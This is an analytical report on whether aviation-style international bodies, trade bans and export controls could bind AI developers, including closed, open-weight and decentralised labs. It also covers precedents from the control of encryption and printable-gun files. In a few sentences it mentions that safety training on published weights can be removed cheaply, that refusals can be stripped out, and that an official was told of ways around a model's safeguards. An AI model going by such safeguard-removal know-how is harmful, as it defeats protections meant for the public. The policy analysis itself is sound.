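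Among states that ICAO audited more than once, scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.3. The average change overall was a gain of about five points. ICAO takes this as a sign that audits improve oversight, but the evidence is weak. A state with an unusually bad first result tends to do better the second time anyway, and ICAO chooses whom to audit partly by risk. A better score also does not prove that fewer aircraft crash.

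A stronger test would compare countries that lost foreign access with similar countries that kept it. Accidents are so rare, however, that even this would struggle. ICAO counted four fatal accidents on 38 million flights in 2025, or 0.11 per million departures. A country with 400,000 departures a year would at that rate expect

0.11 × 0.4 = 0.044 fatal accidents a year, or one in about 23 years

If a downgrade led the country to halve its risk, its accident record would not show the difference for decades. Deaths are an even noisier measure. They rose from 296 to 387 in 2025, although fatal accidents fell from ten to four, because one crash killed 260 people.

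### Where enforcement fails

ICAO said on 27 October 2026 that states' enforcement of the rules of the air, the traffic rules that pilots follow, is "inconsistent, and coordination is often lacking". According to CAPA's *ICAO proposes solutions to improve enforcement of the 'Rules of the Air'*, ICAO's Legal Committee proposed the first guidance on Article 12, in which states accepted in 1944 a duty to prosecute offenders. States still needed a way to find out whom to contact about a suspected violation, so the committee proposed a platform through which one country could report it to the right official in another. The committee also wants to let states use fines, civil actions or retraining instead of relying on criminal prosecution.

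A system that enforces rules by controlling access has a hard time dealing with a pilot who breaks a traffic rule abroad and flies home. The country where it happened has the evidence but no longer has the pilot. Barring the whole airline over one violation would be disproportionate, and the pilot's own government gains little by punishing its citizen for an offence committed elsewhere.

A powerful state can break the rules, as Russia did after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Western sanctions required leasing companies to take back several hundred jets from Russian airlines, and in March Bermuda, where many of the jets were registered, suspended their certificates of airworthiness. Under Article 18 of the Convention, an aircraft cannot be validly registered in two states. Russia passed a law that let its airlines put the jets on the Russian register as well, and they kept flying.

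The usual penalties followed within months. The EU put Russian airlines on its list, the FAA moved Russia to Category 2, and ICAO published a significant safety concern. In October 2022, ICAO's members did not re-elect Russia to the Council. The Russian press reported that even China had refused entry to foreign-owned jets with doubtful papers. Russia still did not return the jets, and 22 of its airlines remained on the EU list in June 2026.

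These penalties took little from Russian airlines, because the EU and the United States had already closed their airspace to them over the war. Russia also gained a great deal by breaking the rule, since giving up the jets would have meant losing much of its passenger fleet. In the earlier condition, *g* was high and *b* was close to zero in the markets that mattered most.

ICAO also has little power over military conflict. Atlasinfo's *L'OACI condamne la violation par l'Iran de l'espace aérien* reports that in 2026 the Council condemned Iran for violating the airspace of seven Arab states and called on it to stop. The Council could do little more because the Convention applies only to civil aircraft and Article 89 preserves states' freedom of action in war. CAPA's *ICAO director of legal affairs* reports that Michael Gill, ICAO's legal director, complained in September 2026 that such disputes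 increasingly take up the time of the bodies that should be developing standards.

### Do states comply because they can, or because treaties ask little?

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states keep most of their treaty commitments most of the time. States negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and once they have joined, following the rules is usually easier than reconsidering them each time. States that fall short usually do so because the text is ambiguous, the government lacks money and trained people, or change takes time, and seldom because they set out to cheat. Chayes and Chayes therefore preferred openness, technical help and persuasion to sanctions, which they thought were mostly a waste of effort.

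The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance is high, but replied that this proves little, because states tend to sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. They called a treaty deep if it requires a large departure from what states would do without it. A deeper treaty makes cheating more profitable (a higher *g* in the earlier condition), so it needs stronger enforcement (a higher *pL*). High compliance with shallow treaties therefore does not show that states would comply with a deep one without penalties.

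Much of aviation law is shallow in this sense. A pilot who ignores the local traffic rules risks a collision, and an airline gains nothing from radio procedures that foreign controllers don't understand. States would follow most such rules without enforcement. Article 38 makes the treaty even shallower, because a state can declare a difference from any standard it finds inconvenient.

But supervising airlines properly is expensive, and the average state fails almost a third of the applicable questions. Chayes and Chayes's view explains much of this. Qualified staff was the lowest-scoring area in 2014, and Thailand's regulator also had too few. Nigeria raised its overall score from 70.23 to 91.45 per cent by April 2026, according to African Pilot (2026). Its preliminary score for airports was 95.16 per cent, up from 57.5 per cent in 2023. A government that did not care about the standards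 would be unlikely to improve this much in three years.

West and central Africa offer a rough test of whether capacity is enough. Between 2014 and 2024, ICAO's average score there for qualified staff rose from 34.5 to 61 per cent, and the score for surveillance rose from 34.5 to 48.5. Yet the score for fixing known safety problems rose only from 28.5 to 35.7. Fixing a problem can mean grounding a local airline, perhaps one that the state owns, and that is unpopular even when inspectors are well trained. New staff may need longer to have an effect, so the figures are not conclusive, but they fit the prediction of Downs and his colleagues that compliance will be worst where it is most burdensome.

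Thailand lost routes and received expert help at the same time, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. The red flag probably prompted the reforms, because the government created a new regulator and made its airlines recertify only after ICAO had published it. The help then made it possible to meet the standard. Such assistance suits a government that wants foreign routes but lacks inspectors. Russia already had plenty of inspectors and engineers, and training would not have persuaded it to return the jets.

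## Would an aviation-style body bind AI developers?

A body modelled on ICAO could bind developers that need customers, chips or cloud services in its member states. It would have much less hold over a model whose weights are already public, because copies can spread without passing through any point where a state could refuse entry, as it can refuse a plane permission to land. In the most detailed proposal for such a body, a trade ban is meant to replace landing rights as the means of enforcement.

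### Certifying governments instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states and leave each state to supervise its own developers. Military and intelligence systems would stay outside it. The scheme would work like this:

1. The IAIO agrees minimum safety standards with national regulators.
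2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and enforces them on the companies in its territory.
3. The IAIO checks whether the state's laws match the standards and whether its regulator can enforce them. If so, it certifies the state.
4. Certified states refuse to import goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states. They may also refuse to sell those states chips and other things that developers need.

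Trager and his colleagues suggest that the standards might require a developer to get a licence before training a model with more than, say, 10²⁴ FLOP, and to tell its regulator beforehand what data and hardware it planned to use. Companies that do a lot of training would need a separate licence. Data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips would also need one. They could not rent computing to an unlicensed developer and would have to report customers who train frontier models.

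The first threshold is fairly low. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times as much compute, so Moonshot would have needed a licence. The limit on data centres would catch less, because a site with just under 1,000 chips could train a model like Kimi K2.5 in about six months without its owner having to report anything. Trager and colleagues recognise that developers might split a training run between small sites, and they expect regulators to revise the FLOP threshold as algorithms improve.

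### Who would detect, decide and withhold

National regulators would look for breaches by companies, and the IAIO would check that the regulators were doing this well. A small state without enough experts could ask the IAIO to inspect its companies directly, which might also make the results more believable. Trager and his colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. He compared its inspections to those of a lift, because a safety notice from the building's owner would not reassure anyone.

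The IAIO would then decide whether to certify the state, and if it refused, the other certified states would withhold market access and chips. Most AI companies want foreign customers and nearly all want chips, so in theory the scheme has an answer to all four questions that any enforcement arrangement faces.

The import ban is the weak point because it would cover any AI used in developing a product. A customs officer can find out where a car was built but not which model helped design it. Trager and his colleagues point to forestry, where certified companies pass wood only to one another and keep records at each step, and to techniques for marking digital files. But records like forestry's would depend on companies admitting they had used a forbidden model.

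A calculation with the earlier condition shows how much this matters. Suppose a country's AI industry makes a profit of 20 a year abroad, and the country gains 10 once by regulating it laxly. Certified states buy a share *s* of those exports, and they recognise and stop a fraction *r* of what they should. The yearly loss is then *b* = 20*sr*. With a discount factor of 0.8, permanent exclusion costs four times as much, or 80*sr*. Even if the IAIO always notices lax regulation, the rule holds only if

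80*sr* > 10, or *sr* > 0.125

Certified states have to stop more than a quarter of the banned goods if they buy half the exports, and more than five-eighths if they buy only a fifth. The share they stop, *r*, is close to 1 for scheduled flights, because an airport almost always notices an airliner. It might be close to zero for products made with a downloaded model.

### Free riders, secrets, rivals and trade law

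Excluding a country is costly, so each state would prefer the others to do it. Trager and his colleagues would make imposing the trade bans a condition of certification. A state that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certificate, so governments would have to make an effort to avoid enforcing the rule. They accept that such an agreement would be harder to launch and could collapse if one important market left. The IAIO would also have to be willing to decertify a powerful member, and its board would inherit the trade ministries' reluctance to punish a valuable partner.

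They cite a 2022 study of international treaties as evidence that trade penalties work. It found that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. They also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and publicly lists countries with weak controls. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. But that figure, like ICAO's audit scores, measures only compliance, and they concede that it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell.

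Governments also worry that foreign inspectors would steal their companies' secrets. Under the IAIO scheme, inspectors would normally deal with the national regulator and would not see the training code. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because good standards may depend on secret knowledge. The right FLOP threshold, for instance, depends on how efficient the best algorithms have become. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA, which lets a few trusted officials see national intelligence, or letting a state recommend a standard without explaining why. They expect these measures to help only partly.

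Rivalry between the United States and China is harder to design around. The great powers all want safe flights, and the nuclear powers all want to stop others from getting the bomb. These powers' interests conflict more in AI, though they share an interest in keeping dangerous open models away from smaller groups that might threaten them. The proposal would reserve board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a separate summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, argues that a few major players could begin alone and that their trade bans would draw in the others.

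It seems plausible that an aviation-style body would bind AI developers if its founders include the United States or China, and doubtful otherwise. A government that bars a foreign airline can count on other airlines to carry the passengers, but a government that barred both American and Chinese models would leave its own companies with few good substitutes. Even a ban on Chinese AI alone would affect many products from other countries, since Singapore's SEA-LION and the American company Cursor have both built on Chinese weights.

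World trade rules are probably the smallest of these obstacles. They forbid arbitrary discrimination but allow measures to protect life, health and national security. On that basis, Trager and his colleagues consider the bans lawful at first sight. They note, however, that lawyers disagree about whether the trade treaties cover AI. A ban would be easier to defend if it were based on an international standard.

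### What an aircraft has that a model lacks

International aviation rules work because an aircraft must land where officials can inspect it. Governments have roughly similar leverage over a closed model, because they can interfere with the servers, payment system and customers its developer needs. But published weights can be downloaded across borders without any official's approval.

In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, Bayer (2025) argues that international bodies are effective only if they control a bottleneck, and suggests creating one for AI. Powerful models would connect to other software only through registered interfaces, and governments could suspend the access keys of developers that broke the rules. But Bayer acknowledges that nothing physical limits the number of interfaces. Someone who runs downloaded weights can write an unregistered one, so the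 plan would mostly bind companies that already sell access.

An aircraft also carries a registration mark and papers that name the responsible state, but a model's origin can be hard to prove once somebody has modified it. If the weights of both the original and the modified model are public, investigators can compare them and may find a resemblance. If a company keeps the modified model on its own servers, outsiders see only its answers. A developer can also train a new model on an old one's answers, and the two may then have no weights in common.

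Airlines also have reason to care about safety even without a regulator, because a crash kills their own customers and crew and destroys an expensive aircraft. But when a stranger uses a published model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer, and the developer may lose nothing. Trager and his colleagues want new liability laws to make developers pay for some of that harm. Such laws would work best against a company with assets in a country whose courts can reach it.

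Governments broadly agree on what makes an aircraft safe, but not on what makes AI safe. Alan Tan, who teaches aviation law at the National University of Singapore, makes this point in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*. In the same article, the founder of a Singapore start-up proposes lighter duties for small AI companies, since a radio-controlled plane does not need the rules for an A380. But size is a much weaker guide to danger in AI than in aviation, because a very small group can hold a perfect copy of a very capable model.

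The IAIO would also need to renew its certificates far more often than ICAO audits its members. At its 2025 pace, ICAO would audit each member about once a decade, which is tolerable because aircraft and regulators change slowly. But open-weight models reach the level of today's closed ones in roughly half a year, so a certificate renewed once a decade would be little evidence of how well a regulator controls current models.

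### The three test cases under the scheme

What the IAIO could do depends on whether the developer's home state has joined:

| Developer | Home state certified | Home state uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratory | The regulator can refuse a licence, and large data centres must then turn the developer away | The developer loses customers in certified states, and perhaps its chips |
| Open-weight laboratory | The regulator can stop publication beforehand | The developer loses paid services and perhaps its chips, but people in certified states can still download the weights |
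| Scattered group | The government can pursue members who live there, if the group's training run is large enough to need a licence | Members lose very little, because the group sells nothing |

The aviation model fits closed laboratories best, because a laboratory's own government can stop it quickly, and if that government won't, other states can take away something the laboratory values.

Whether an aviation-style body could bind an open-weight developer depends almost entirely on the developer's home regulator. Under the proposal, a licence would require security measures against unauthorised copying of the weights and some kinds of further training. A developer cannot enforce either once it has published the weights, so regulators would in effect decide which large models a company may publish. If the home state stays out, certified states can only threaten the company with the loss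 of business and chips, and the threat works only if the company takes it seriously before release. Trager and his colleagues write that a trained model is harder to contain, so they emphasise controls before and during training.

A scattered group of developers would escape most of these rules. Covenant-72B used about half the computation that would require a licence. Nous Research's target is ten times as high and would require one, but no contributor would need to own 1,000 chips, so perhaps no data centre would have to report the run. A group that only modified published weights would probably stay far below every limit.

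### The European Union's power to refuse a model

Part of this scheme already exists in the European Union, whose AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act regulates developers directly rather than certifying foreign governments, so it is more like the EU's bans on individual airlines than an ICAO audit.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act partly exempts open models. It requires developers to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build on their models. Neither duty applies if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

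The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not it publishes the weights. Epoch AI's estimate puts Kimi K2.5 below the compute threshold. Moonshot could therefore claim the exemption if its licence qualifies, unless the European Commission used its power under the Act to designate the model on other grounds.

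The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, which is too short a time to show whether they deter anyone.

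An order to withdraw a model could work within hours against a closed laboratory, but against an open-weight laboratory it would end only downloads from the company and its paid service. The threat of a fine may still influence what the company publishes next, especially if it earns much of its money in Europe.

The EU AI Act barely applies to the scattered developers who modify open-weight models. It defines supply to the market as supply in the course of a commercial activity, so volunteers might argue that it doesn't cover them. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also suggest treating someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and removing a model's safety training takes far less than that.

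European rules sometimes spread without a treaty. Trager and his colleagues note that the EU's data-protection regulation influenced company policies and laws in at least 120 countries. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), an essay by the Chinese legal scholar Jianyun Huang, finds that the AI Act has not yet had a comparable influence abroad. Companies also had more reason to follow the earlier regulation, because those that handle Europeans' data usually want to keep them as customers.

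### What governments have proposed

No government has proposed anything as strong as the IAIO. Singapore has drawn the comparison with aviation most openly. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said on 17 September 2026 that AI may eventually need a safety regime like that of civil aviation. She added that more research and testing are needed, but that Singapore must start building safeguards now, as it adopts AI.

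Four days later Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It carried the names of 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. The appeal calls on companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation. It asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister compared this institution to the IAEA, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026).

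The appeal is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it creates no agency and defines no thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at the launch. More than 30 countries have since backed it. They have some leverage because they include the Netherlands, home to ASML, but they do not include the United States or China, which have most of the world's frontier computing.

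Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that Mistral was among the companies that signed the Paris Call, a French-led declaration of November 2026, and promised shutdown mechanisms. Mistral publishes weights for some of its models, so it can shut down its own servers but not the copies that other people run. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

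China has gone furthest in building an organisation. It proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). None of the 29 was a G7 or EU country, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. By November there were 38 founding members, and that month China became the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

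Huang's essay argues that WAICO should have binding standards and the power to monitor compliance, but the organisation's published tasks are milder. The RCC, a grouping of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists the main ones as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting an open-source ecosystem, none of which involves excluding anyone. Members would also be unlikely to agree on limits to publishing open models through an organisation that exists partly to spread them.

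The rival groups overlap a little, since Kazakhstan has joined WAICO and also signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. The United Nations has set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every country, and a scientific panel to collect evidence on AI. These may help governments agree on the facts, but neither can make a developer do anything.

### Reporting accidents without punishing anyone

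Supporters of an "ICAO for AI" think shared standards and incident reports would be worth having even if nobody enforced them. An essay in the newsletter Regroup Playbook bases this case on the Chicago negotiations of 1944. The United States wanted open competition, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and control fares. They never fully settled the dispute and left landing rights to deals between pairs of countries. Meanwhile, the technical committees agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. An AI body could similarly leave chips and export controls to smaller groups and work on the safety questions that rivals can agree on.

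Aviation accident investigators try to find out what happened and prevent a repetition, not to assign blame. Pilots and airlines can report honest mistakes and near misses without fear that someone will use the reports against them in court, though regulators still punish gross negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. Everyone uses the same categories, so investigators in one country can learn from incidents in another. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed something similar for AI on 28 October 2026. According to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, he wants interested countries to begin with a pilot programme covering near misses as well as serious failures.

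This could work without penalties because participants give up little. A laboratory that reports a failure risks some embarrassment and gets its competitors' reports in return. If the law protects the reports, *g*, the gain from keeping quiet, may be small enough for habit and reputation to outweigh it. Companies also have commercial reasons to want common standards. The Regroup Playbook essay cites a warning from the International Chamber of Commerce that differing national standards already raise costs. Firms that audit models also want a recognised benchmark.

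Huang goes further and attributes ICAO's success to openness, because states must declare their departures from its standards where all the others can see them. Openness is only part of the explanation. Thailand rebuilt its regulator after its airlines lost the chance to open new routes, and a published finding without that consequence might have achieved much less. Voluntary reporting is also least effective when the temptation to hide a problem is greatest, since a laboratory that has concealed a serious problem to protect a launch is unlikely to report it.

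Developers of open-weight models cannot see how other people use their published weights, so accident reports would have to come from the companies that run the copies, the cloud providers and the victims. When investigators find a fault in an aircraft type, regulators can ground every aircraft of that type until somebody fixes it. A report about a published model cannot lead to a recall, but hospitals and software companies can learn from it which attack to prepare for, and it can give the next developer a reason not to publish.

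## Can export controls stop the release of model weights?

An export control can stop a company from publishing a model's weights if the government acts before the files go online and the company has something to lose. It cannot recall files that are already online. In 2026 the United States used export law to cut off access to two closed models. China proposed export licences for its most advanced weights, but promised to approve open releases almost automatically.

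### Exports without a shipment

US export controls cover services, information and money as well as goods and technology (Cremean, 2026), so an export can happen without a shipment. Emailing a controlled file to Berlin is an export, and so is showing it to a foreign engineer in California, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

For a controlled file, the American procedure is roughly this:

1. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists a technology, usually with a technical threshold and a set of destinations.
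2. The developer works out whether its file is on the list.
3. If it is, the developer applies for an export licence and names the recipient and the intended use.
4. BIS consults other departments and then approves, attaches conditions or refuses.
5. Anyone who deliberately exports without permission risks up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also forbid other companies to supply the offender with goods that fall under US export rules.

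The ban on supplies is outcasting with a state behind it.

Publication fits this procedure badly because there is no recipient to name. A file on a public website is available in every country at once, including those for which BIS would refuse a licence.

US export controls exclude most published software and technology, meaning material that anyone can obtain and pass on freely. This is partly to protect speech and research, and requiring a licence to send someone a file they could download would also achieve little. But the exclusion lets a developer free its own weights from control by publishing them, even if it would have needed a licence to send them to a single foreign partner.

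### The American rule of January 2025

The Biden administration accepted that result when it first controlled weights. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created category 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to The National Law Review, exporting them to any country required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse for exports outside a short list of allies. The rule also covered weights that a foreign company had trained abroad in a data centre built around American chips.

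Published weights were exempt, no matter how much computing was used to train them. BIS reasoned that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that this left most open development outside the system. The exemption made little difference at first, because the largest published model of the time, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with only about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

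The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody can say how well it would have worked. The announcement was only a press release and an instruction to staff. In July 2026, the National Law Review found category 4E091 still in the regulations, and the Commerce Department was promising a replacement that would formally repeal it. Until that repeal, the department could start enforcing the old text again without notice.

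### The letters of June 2026

The US government soon went further than the abandoned rule by treating the use of a closed model over the internet as an export. Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to someone in the administration that Thursday about ways to get around the model's safeguards. On Friday at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from BIS telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. BIS does not have to consult anyone or publish the letter.

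The export order required a licence for foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners on Anthropic's own staff in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American customers, as the law firm Mayer Brown recounts on Mondaq (2026).

A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It did not cover Fable 5, which returned on 1 July.

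The Commerce Department gave two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Its own regulations let it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown's lawyers considered this use of both powers new. BIS had previously controlled weights and source code, but never a model as such. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that remote use of software was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which implies that BIS did not already have it. The regulation on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. A customer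 with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

Anthropic, whose staff, servers and bank accounts were within reach of American officials, switched the models off without waiting for a court to consider the legal doubts.

The government acted within three days of the release, but even that would have been too slow for published weights. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, downloading Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes takes

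1.4 × 10¹² × 8 / 10⁹ = 11,200 seconds, or about three hours

In three days, that one connection could have carried 23 complete copies.

### China's Announcement 48

Chinese officials were discussing limits on overseas access to AI models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai by early July, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Six of the 23 would be banned from export and the other 17 would need a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide to the draft by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

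The licence requirement covers the core technology of large models, including weights, source code and architecture. It applies to a model that meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten.

ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported that no released Chinese model was thought to meet the first test on 20 October. The largest training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Four models, including Kimi K3, met the second test.

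The two tests give such different results because large Chinese models usually activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters but, as its name indicates, uses about 95 billion at a time. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, it would reach the FLOP threshold only after training on

10²⁶ / (6 × 9.5 × 10¹⁰) = 1.75 × 10¹⁴ tokens

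That is 175 trillion tokens, almost nine times what Nous Research planned for its decentralised run. A parameter limit covers such models, but a developer can avoid it by designing a model with slightly fewer than two trillion parameters.

The top-ten test is much broader. A model can qualify on overall performance or on a narrower measure, such as training efficiency or the number of requests it handles worldwide. The draft does not name a ranking body, and rankings often disagree, so officials could probably apply this test to almost any leading Chinese model.

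The draft does not affect most online use. According to the ministry's answers to journalists, reproduced by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app or a programming interface without an export licence. A company would need a licence to install the model on servers abroad, though approval would be automatic in lower-risk cases such as installation on its own overseas cloud.

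The controls would not cover weights that are already public. Developers would need a licence for a new open release but could get it almost as soon as they declared the export. The ministry also promised easier exports for cooperation among members of WAICO, the China-led AI organisation.

The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* says that exporters notice little change for now, but that officials could later slow or end the automatic approvals. It adds that foreigners who use a model online still depend on a Chinese provider, unlike those who have its weights. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, likewise thinks Beijing is showing that it could stop the outflow without doing so yet.

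However, automatic approval applies only to the restricted technologies. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the proposed bans, which include AI technology that generates malicious code, evades detection and can attack critical infrastructure or core government systems. A developer whose model fell under this ban might have no lawful way to publish it.

The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the new catalogue is in force, exporters must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let a foreign owner take control of it. They must also register exports that they had begun but not completed by 16 October. For each export, they must state who will receive the technology, where, for what purpose and at what price. According to ChinaTalk, no earlier revision of the catalogue included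 such a system. The newsletter links the rule on foreign owners to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities had the sale reversed after a security review. Under the new rule, a laboratory could not escape the controls by moving its legal home abroad.

The consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the catalogue changes as a proposal. Registration was therefore compulsory, but the new licence requirements and bans were not yet in force.

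The American and Chinese measures cover almost opposite things:

| | Use over the internet | Private transfer of weights abroad | New open release | Weights already public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule of January 2025 (not enforced) | Not covered | Licence above 10²⁶ FLOP | Exempt | Exempt |
| US letters of June 2026 (two closed models) | Licence | Licence | Did not arise | Did not arise |
| Announcement 48 (draft) | Mostly not covered | Licence for restricted models | Licence, nearly automatic | Exempt |

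### Have Chinese developers become more cautious?

By mid-November, Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Tencent cut back the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The proposed ban on attack tools could explain this. A model is more likely to qualify for automatic approval if its developer removes the dangerous abilities. Removing them during training may also be a better safeguard than teaching the model to refuse, because a user who strips out the refusals still does not get the full ability. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that the method balances cost and effectiveness well but cannot eliminate the risk.

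But the companies had other reasons to be careful. Z.ai carried out security reviews before it published GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft appeared. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. China's economic planning agency was also speeding up new safety standards. American companies had been restricting their most capable hacking models for months without any Chinese rule requiring it.

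Money is another possible motive, since a company can more easily charge for a model that nobody else can run. Alibaba had already kept its large Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, so withholding one more flagship model is weak evidence that the draft changed anything.

Other developers kept publishing. A social-media account of China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open releases, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. State media have an interest in reassuring the industry, but the report suggests that registration took less than a week. The draft may have encouraged some releases. ChinaTalk points out that because public weights are exempt, developers have a reason to publish large models before the final rule arrives.

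Comparing releases above and below the two-trillion-parameter line would provide better evidence. If the rule affects developers' decisions, they will probably build more models just below the line, or publish those and keep the larger ones closed. Two months of releases are too few to show whether this is happening.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Governments have tried to control published files before. In the early 1990s US law treated strong encryption software as a weapon, so exporting it required a State Department licence. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free email encryption program, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book, which anyone could export. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the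 printed code of a later version and turned it back into working software.

The controls did affect large companies. Browser makers such as Netscape sold versions with deliberately weak encryption abroad, because they had products and customers to protect. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using weak encryption left over from that period.

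The controls also led to a dispute over free speech. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeal judges ruled that his source code was protected expression and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The system gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for decisions, and gave applicants no proper access to a court.

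The ruling never became binding precedent because the court withdrew it after agreeing to rehear the case. The government relaxed the controls in January 2000, before the court issued a new decision. A different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, but did not decide whether the controls were lawful.

After January 2000, Americans could publish encryption source code freely as long as they notified the government. China's near-automatic licence for open models is fairly similar, except that Beijing keeps the legal power to refuse.

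### Printable guns

The American controls on gun files were harder to remove. In May 2013 the Texas group Defense Distributed posted plans for a 3D-printed plastic pistol. Users downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the group to take the plans down while it considered whether they needed an export licence. The group complied, but copies remained on file-sharing sites.

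Defense Distributed sued on free-speech grounds, among others. In 2016 an appeals court refused to suspend the controls while the case continued, because of the possible harm to national security. It did not decide whether the files were speech. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication. Several states objected, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the change because the government had not justified it properly.

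US export rules generally exclude published information, but regulators can make exceptions. In 2020 the government moved most files for 3D-printed guns to the Commerce Department's rules, which still control a file posted on the open internet if a printer can use it directly to make a gun's frame or receiver. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could try to write a similar exception for model weights above some threshold.

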